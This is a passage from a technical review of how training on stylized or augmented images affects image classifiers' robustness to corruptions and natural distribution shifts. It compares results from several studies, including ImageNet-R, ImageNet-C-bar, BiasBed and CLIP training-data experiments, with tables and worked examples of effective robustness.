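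A better experiment would keep the images the same and change only which cue predicts the label. Researchers could stylize photographs of one class with textures from another, then train two networks on the same set, one to classify by shape and the other by texture. Both would also train on the same ordinary photographs so that they could still do the normal task. Hermann and colleagues have already trained networks on conflict images with each kind of label, but only to compare how easily they learned each cue, and did not test them on corruptions.

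If variety in the training images explains the robustness, the network trained to name shapes and the one trained to name textures should do about equally well on corrupted photographs, and both should beat a third network trained only on ordinary photographs. If shape use explains it, the network trained to name shapes should do better, especially in noise and snow. The comparison would be fair only if both networks had similar accuracy on ordinary photographs, since learning to name textures could lower that accuracy too. Testing the same networks on sketches would show whether the answer differs for artistic style.

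## Checking the gains on natural distribution shifts

In 2020, two research groups studied whether gains on simulated corruptions carry over to natural shifts and reached opposite conclusions. Taori and colleagues concluded that methods for improving robustness rarely help with natural shifts, while Hendrycks and colleagues reported clear gains on new collections of real images. Their measurements mostly agree, and they reached different conclusions mainly because they tested different kinds of shift.

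### Separating robustness from accuracy

A classifier with higher clean accuracy usually does better on shifted images too. Taori and colleagues compared clean and shifted accuracy for 78 ImageNet networks that had no special robustness training. On ImageNetV2, the second ImageNet test set, clean accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly. They therefore give a method credit only for accuracy above this prediction, which they call effective robustness. With $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the clean accuracy of classifier $f$, $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on shifted images, and $\beta(x)$ for the shifted accuracy that ordinary networks reach at clean accuracy $x$, it is

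$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

To find $\beta$, they convert each accuracy $p$ to the logarithm of its odds, $p/(1-p)$, and fit a line to the ordinary networks:

$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a\,\log\frac{x}{1-x} + b$$

On this scale, a prediction always stays between 0% and 100%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shift halves an ordinary network's odds of being right ($a = 1$ and $b = -\log 2$). Network A is 80% accurate on clean images and 75% on shifted ones, while network B is 90% accurate on clean images and 76% on shifted ones. A's clean odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so its predicted odds under the shift are 2, or 66.7% accuracy. Its effective robustness is 75 − 66.7 = 8.3 points. B's clean odds are 9, so its predicted odds are 4.5, or 81.8% accuracy, and its effective robustness is 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points.

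A useful method needs both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness, which is Taori and colleagues' term for the change in accuracy on shifted images. If developers had produced A by changing how they trained B, effective robustness would have risen by 14 points, but accuracy on shifted images would have fallen from 76% to 75%, a relative robustness of −1 point.

### Small effects on new photographs

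The comparison by Taori and colleagues includes several ResNet-50s trained on stylized or distorted images:

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.13 | 41.59 | −0.77 |
| Stylized-ImageNet alone | 60.18 | 39.42 | 1.40 |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 74.59 | 47.91 | 0.55 |
| AugMix | 77.54 | 50.78 | −0.53 |
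| DeepAugment | 76.66 | 53.91 | 0.73 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.82 | 58.29 | −0.08 |

*Results from Taori and colleagues; corruption accuracy is their average over a set that includes the ImageNet-C corruptions.*

DeepAugment and AugMix together raised corruption accuracy by almost 17 points but left effective robustness on ImageNetV2 close to zero. Differences of about a point mean little, because four ordinary ResNet-50s in the same comparison range from −0.77 to 0.31. The network trained only on stylized images has the highest effective robustness in the table, but its clean accuracy is 16 points lower than the ordinary network's. It must also be much less accurate on ImageNetV2, so its relative robustness is negative.

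Across all the networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and 0.06 with effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. The correlation was stronger for two sets of single video frames, at 0.60 and 0.50, so even in this study the amount of transfer depended on the shift.

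Only training on much larger and more varied datasets helped with several natural shifts, and it did not always work. Networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of about 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, but the figure was −0.23 for a ResNet-101 pretrained on 300 million images collected by Google.

### Four new test sets

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that existing natural test sets change the camera, place, time and other conditions all at once, which makes it hard to tell what a method helps with. They built four new ones:

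- **ImageNet-R** has 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, mostly from Flickr searches such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid annotators and then graduate students checked the labels. ImageNet's own annotators had instructions to collect only photographs.
- **StreetView StoreFronts** has photographs of 20 kinds of business. The training images come from the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, all taken with a new camera system. Each shifted test set changes only the year, the camera or the country, which becomes France.
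- **DeepFashion Remixed** has photographs of clothing. Its eight shifted test sets change the size of the item, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom.
- **Real Blurry Images** has 1,000 photographs of 100 ImageNet classes, found by adding "blurry" to Flickr searches.

They then compared several ways of training a ResNet-50:

| Training method | ImageNet-R error | Real blur error | Storefront error: familiar / French | Clothing score: familiar / shifted |
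|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9 | 58.7 | 27.2 / 56.7 | 77.6 / 55.1 |
| Speckle noise | 62.1 | 56.9 | 28.5 / 57.4 | 78.9 / 55.8 |
| Style transfer | 58.5 | 56.7 | 29.9 / 59.3 | 80.2 / 57.1 |
| AugMix | 58.9 | 54.4 | 26.6 / 55.4 | 80.4 / 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 54.2 | 30.5 / 59.1 | 79.7 / 56.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2 | 51.7 | – | – |

*Figures in percent, from Hendrycks and colleagues. Lower error is better. The clothing score is mean average precision, which suits photographs with several items; higher is better.*

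The gains on ImageNet-R are large, and better clean accuracy cannot explain them. Style transfer lowered the error by 5.4 points even though it raised the error on ordinary photographs of the same classes from 7.9% to 8.9%. Taori and colleagues later tested DeepAugment combined with AugMix on ImageNet-R and found an effective robustness of 10.2 points. The two groups therefore agree that altered training images can help with renditions.

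Simulated blur can indicate which methods will help on real blurry photographs, but it exaggerates how much. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the average error on ImageNet-C's four blurs by 20 points, from 65% to 45%, but cut the error on real blurry photographs by 7 points. The set of real photographs is small enough that style transfer's 2-point gain on it could be due to chance.

On storefronts, every network's error roughly doubled on French photographs, and style transfer and DeepAugment did slightly worse than ordinary training. Style transfer added 2.7 points of error on familiar storefronts and 2.6 on French ones, so it did not reduce the effect of the change of country. Only AugMix helped, lowering error by about a point. The changes of year and camera hardly affected any network, which left little room for improvement.

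On clothing, the gains on shifted images mostly followed accuracy on familiar images. Style transfer raised the score by 2.6 points on familiar images and by 2.0 on shifted ones. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger labelled collection of about 14 million images, raised both scores by 3.2 points. Style transfer did help with heavily hidden clothes, raising the score from 41.2% to 43.2%. Random erasing, which imitates hidden objects, reached 42.6%.

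### Which shifts the methods address

The results make sense if each method helps mainly with the kind of variation it adds. A plush toy or a blurred photograph differs from an ordinary photograph in texture and other patterns among neighboring pixels, which style transfer and DeepAugment also vary. A French pharmacy differs from an American one in the design of the building and shop front. Neither method can add this kind of difference, because both keep the layout of the original image.

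Eisenhardt and colleagues found an improvement on real driving scenes, which fits this pattern because the shift there is mainly in color and texture. Diffusion models can also produce new layouts, but they helped little with DomainNet's simple line drawings.

Developers can use the same reasoning before they choose a method. If the new images come from a camera with more noise or blur, altered copies of the existing training images are worth trying. If the images come from a country with different buildings, photographs from that country are more likely to help.

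### Similarity between training and test corruptions

A gain on ImageNet-C can come from training images that happen to look like its corruptions. For example, AugMix blends shifted copies of an image, which looks much like motion blur. To measure this similarity, Mintun and colleagues pass 100 images through an ordinary classifier with and without a given change, and average the difference in the features just before the final layer. The result, $f(t)$, is a list of numbers that describes the change $t$. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is

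$$d = \min_{a \in A}\,\lVert f(a) - \bar f_c \rVert$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the method's changes and $\bar f_c$ is the average of $f$ over examples of the corruption.

Suppose $f$ is one-dimensional, the corruption averages 10, and three sampled augmentations have values 0, 2 and 9. The distance is 1 because only the closest augmentation counts, even though the average augmentation is more than 6 away. The closest one matters because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

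Their alternative to ImageNet-C is ImageNet-$\bar{\text{C}}$. They started with 30 new corruptions, including warps, color distortions and patterns that hide parts of the image, and kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C. They also adjusted the severities so that an ordinary network made about as many errors on both sets. If a robust network makes more errors on ImageNet-$\bar{\text{C}}$ than on ImageNet-C, its gain therefore depended partly on the original corruptions.

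| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-$\bar{\text{C}}$ (%) | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| Patches of Gaussian noise | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

*Errors from Mintun and colleagues for ResNet-50; the last column follows from them. The DeepAugment networks had different training settings.*

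All the methods still helped, but stylization kept only a third of its gain. Mintun and colleagues suggest that stylization helps mainly with corruptions of fine detail, which are less common in the new set. Similarity to the ImageNet-C corruptions does not obviously explain the loss, because stylized images don't look like any of them.

The gains also vary widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error on one kind of patterned noise from 79.0% to 48.0%, but on a corruption called inverse sparkles only from 76.7% to 74.3%. A slightly different choice of ten corruptions could change which method looks best. Researchers should therefore tune a method on one set of corruptions and test it on another that looks different.

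Mintun and colleagues think similarity may also explain the dispute over whether robustness to simulated corruptions carries over to natural shifts. If so, it should carry over to real images that look similar to the simulated ones, as blurry photographs do to simulated blur, but not to images that differ in some other way.

### Choice of checkpoint and random seed

Two training runs with the same method can give different results because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. Accuracy on shifted images also rises and falls during a single run. Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues measured both effects in *BiasBed* (2022) by training networks ten times with each of eight methods and testing them after every pass through the data.

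How researchers choose the final checkpoint, or saved version of the network, can matter more than the method. On images that show only edges, ordinary training reached 32.6% accuracy when the researchers picked the checkpoint with the best test score, but 22.6% when they picked the one with the best accuracy on ordinary validation images. Choosing by test score is a form of cheating, because developers cannot test on images they have not yet seen. Researchers who chose this way for their own method but not for the baseline could report a 10-point gain from a method that has no effect.

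With checkpoints chosen on ordinary validation images, accuracy on ImageNet-R was 22.8% for ordinary training, 25.0% for stylized images alone, and 26.5% or 27.8% for DeepAugment, depending on which image-to-image network made the images. Hendrycks and colleagues reported much higher scores, including 36.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so comparisons make sense only within each study.

Kalischek and colleagues then ranked the methods on each dataset and tested whether their average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. When they left out datasets that resembled some method's training images, no method was significantly better than ordinary training. The p-value for the better DeepAugment version was 0.24, meaning that if it and ordinary training were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time.

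The gains on ImageNet-R may still be real. Stylized images raised accuracy there by 2.2 points, while the standard deviation across the ten runs was at most 0.4. Ranks ignore the size of a gain, and a test with only a few datasets can easily miss a real difference. Kalischek and colleagues themselves warn that a result without statistical significance does not prove two methods equal. But the same networks lost 18 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which is a good reason not to call the method better overall.

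A convincing claim of gains on natural distribution shifts needs several runs of both the new method and the baseline, a rule for choosing checkpoints that does not use the shifted test images, and separate results for each test set.

### A strong simple baseline

Much of the benefit on ImageNet-R is available without style transfer or image-to-image networks. AugMix uses only simple image operations, yet its error of 58.9% nearly matched style transfer's 58.5%. It also lowered the error on ordinary photographs, whereas style transfer raised it. An ordinary ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, reached 58.7%. Altered images can still improve a larger network. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error of ResNeXt-101, which is larger still, from 57.5% to 47.9%.

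The benefit of new training images can also shrink when the baseline already uses strong augmentation. *ForAug* (2025) tested controlled compositions of images as training data, using ten networks and five augmentation recipes. For smaller networks, the gain in ImageNet accuracy shrank when the recipe included RandAugment with Mixup or CutMix. Larger networks gained more, and the images sometimes helped with later fine-tuning even when they did not improve ImageNet accuracy. Comparing the method only with weakly augmented training would have overstated its benefit for small networks.

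### Models pretrained on web-scale data

Many classifiers now start from a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images. These already include drawings, toys, blurred photographs and compressed images, so training on stylized or distorted copies may help less than it did for networks trained only on ImageNet.

By 2020, pretraining a ResNeXt-101 on a billion Instagram images had already cut its ImageNet-R error from 57.5% to 24.2%, compared with 47.9% from DeepAugment and AugMix. On ImageNet-C, DeepAugment and AugMix did better. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram has many artistic renditions, so ImageNet-R may not have been a real shift for the pretrained model. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet-R error only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

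Later models have left little room for improvement on ImageNet-R. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports ImageNet-R "attack success rates" of 6.3% to 9.5% for four large CLIP models with the same design but different training data. These rates may not exactly match ordinary error rates, but they suggest that large web-trained models now recognize most renditions.

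In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and Rusak (2023) removed web images that closely resembled the test images and retrained CLIP. Its overall accuracy stayed high, but millions of other drawings and paintings remained in the training data, so the result doesn't establish that CLIP can handle unfamiliar styles.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole category. They trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions and applied it to about 200 million images from LAION, a public web collection. At least 7.9% were renditions, or about 16 million images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They then trained CLIP from scratch on equally large sets with and without renditions:

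| Training images (57 million in each set) | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| Photographs and 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| Random web images | 37.6 | 40.7 |

*Results from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, averaged over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.*

When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on them fell by almost half, while its accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Its apparent robustness to artistic style therefore comes largely from training on artistic images. A very large set of photographs did not make up for the missing renditions, so models trained only on photographs still have the problem that stylized training images address. Web-trained models mostly avoid it because they have trained on millions of real renditions.

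Common corruptions also test robustness less well than they used to. *LAION-C* found ImageNet-C's blur, noise and compression in ordinary web images. Across 58 models, average accuracy on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60%, and the scores of recent models had leveled off. The LAION-C benchmark instead uses six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding an image as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers.

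Training on altered images can still help a model pretrained on web-scale data if the distortion is new to it. In *LAION-C*, a large CLIP-based transformer averaged about 57% accuracy over the six distortions. After fine-tuning on ImageNet images with the same distortions, it averaged about 88%, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The 88% is an upper limit, because the training and test distortions were the same.

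Evidence is weaker when the training images do not match the test images. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) trained a CLIP-based classifier on 100 ImageNet classes with counterfactually edited images. Accuracy rose from 72.8% to 76.7% under Gaussian noise and from 87.9% to 90.0% under blur, but clean accuracy also rose, from 89.5% to 92.7%. The average gain across noise, blur, brightness and contrast was about 3.0 points, slightly less than the gain on clean images. The editing seems to have improved the classifier's overall accuracy without making it more robust relative to its clean accuracy.

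Web-scale pretraining does not guarantee robustness to noise either. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) compared vision transformers of the same size and found that CLIP models tended to fall in the rankings when the images were noisy, mainly because of the mean and standard deviation used to rescale pixel values during preprocessing. Replacing CLIP's usual values with those from another family of networks improved robustness. Developers should check these settings before they generate new training images to improve robustness to noise.

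None of these studies trained a web-scale model on stylized or DeepAugment images and tested it on renditions, so it is still unclear how much such images add. Researchers could find out by training CLIP with and without stylized copies, first on the photographs-only set from Mayilvahanan and colleagues and then on random web images. If stylization can replace real renditions, it should help considerably with the photographs-only set and much less with the web images.
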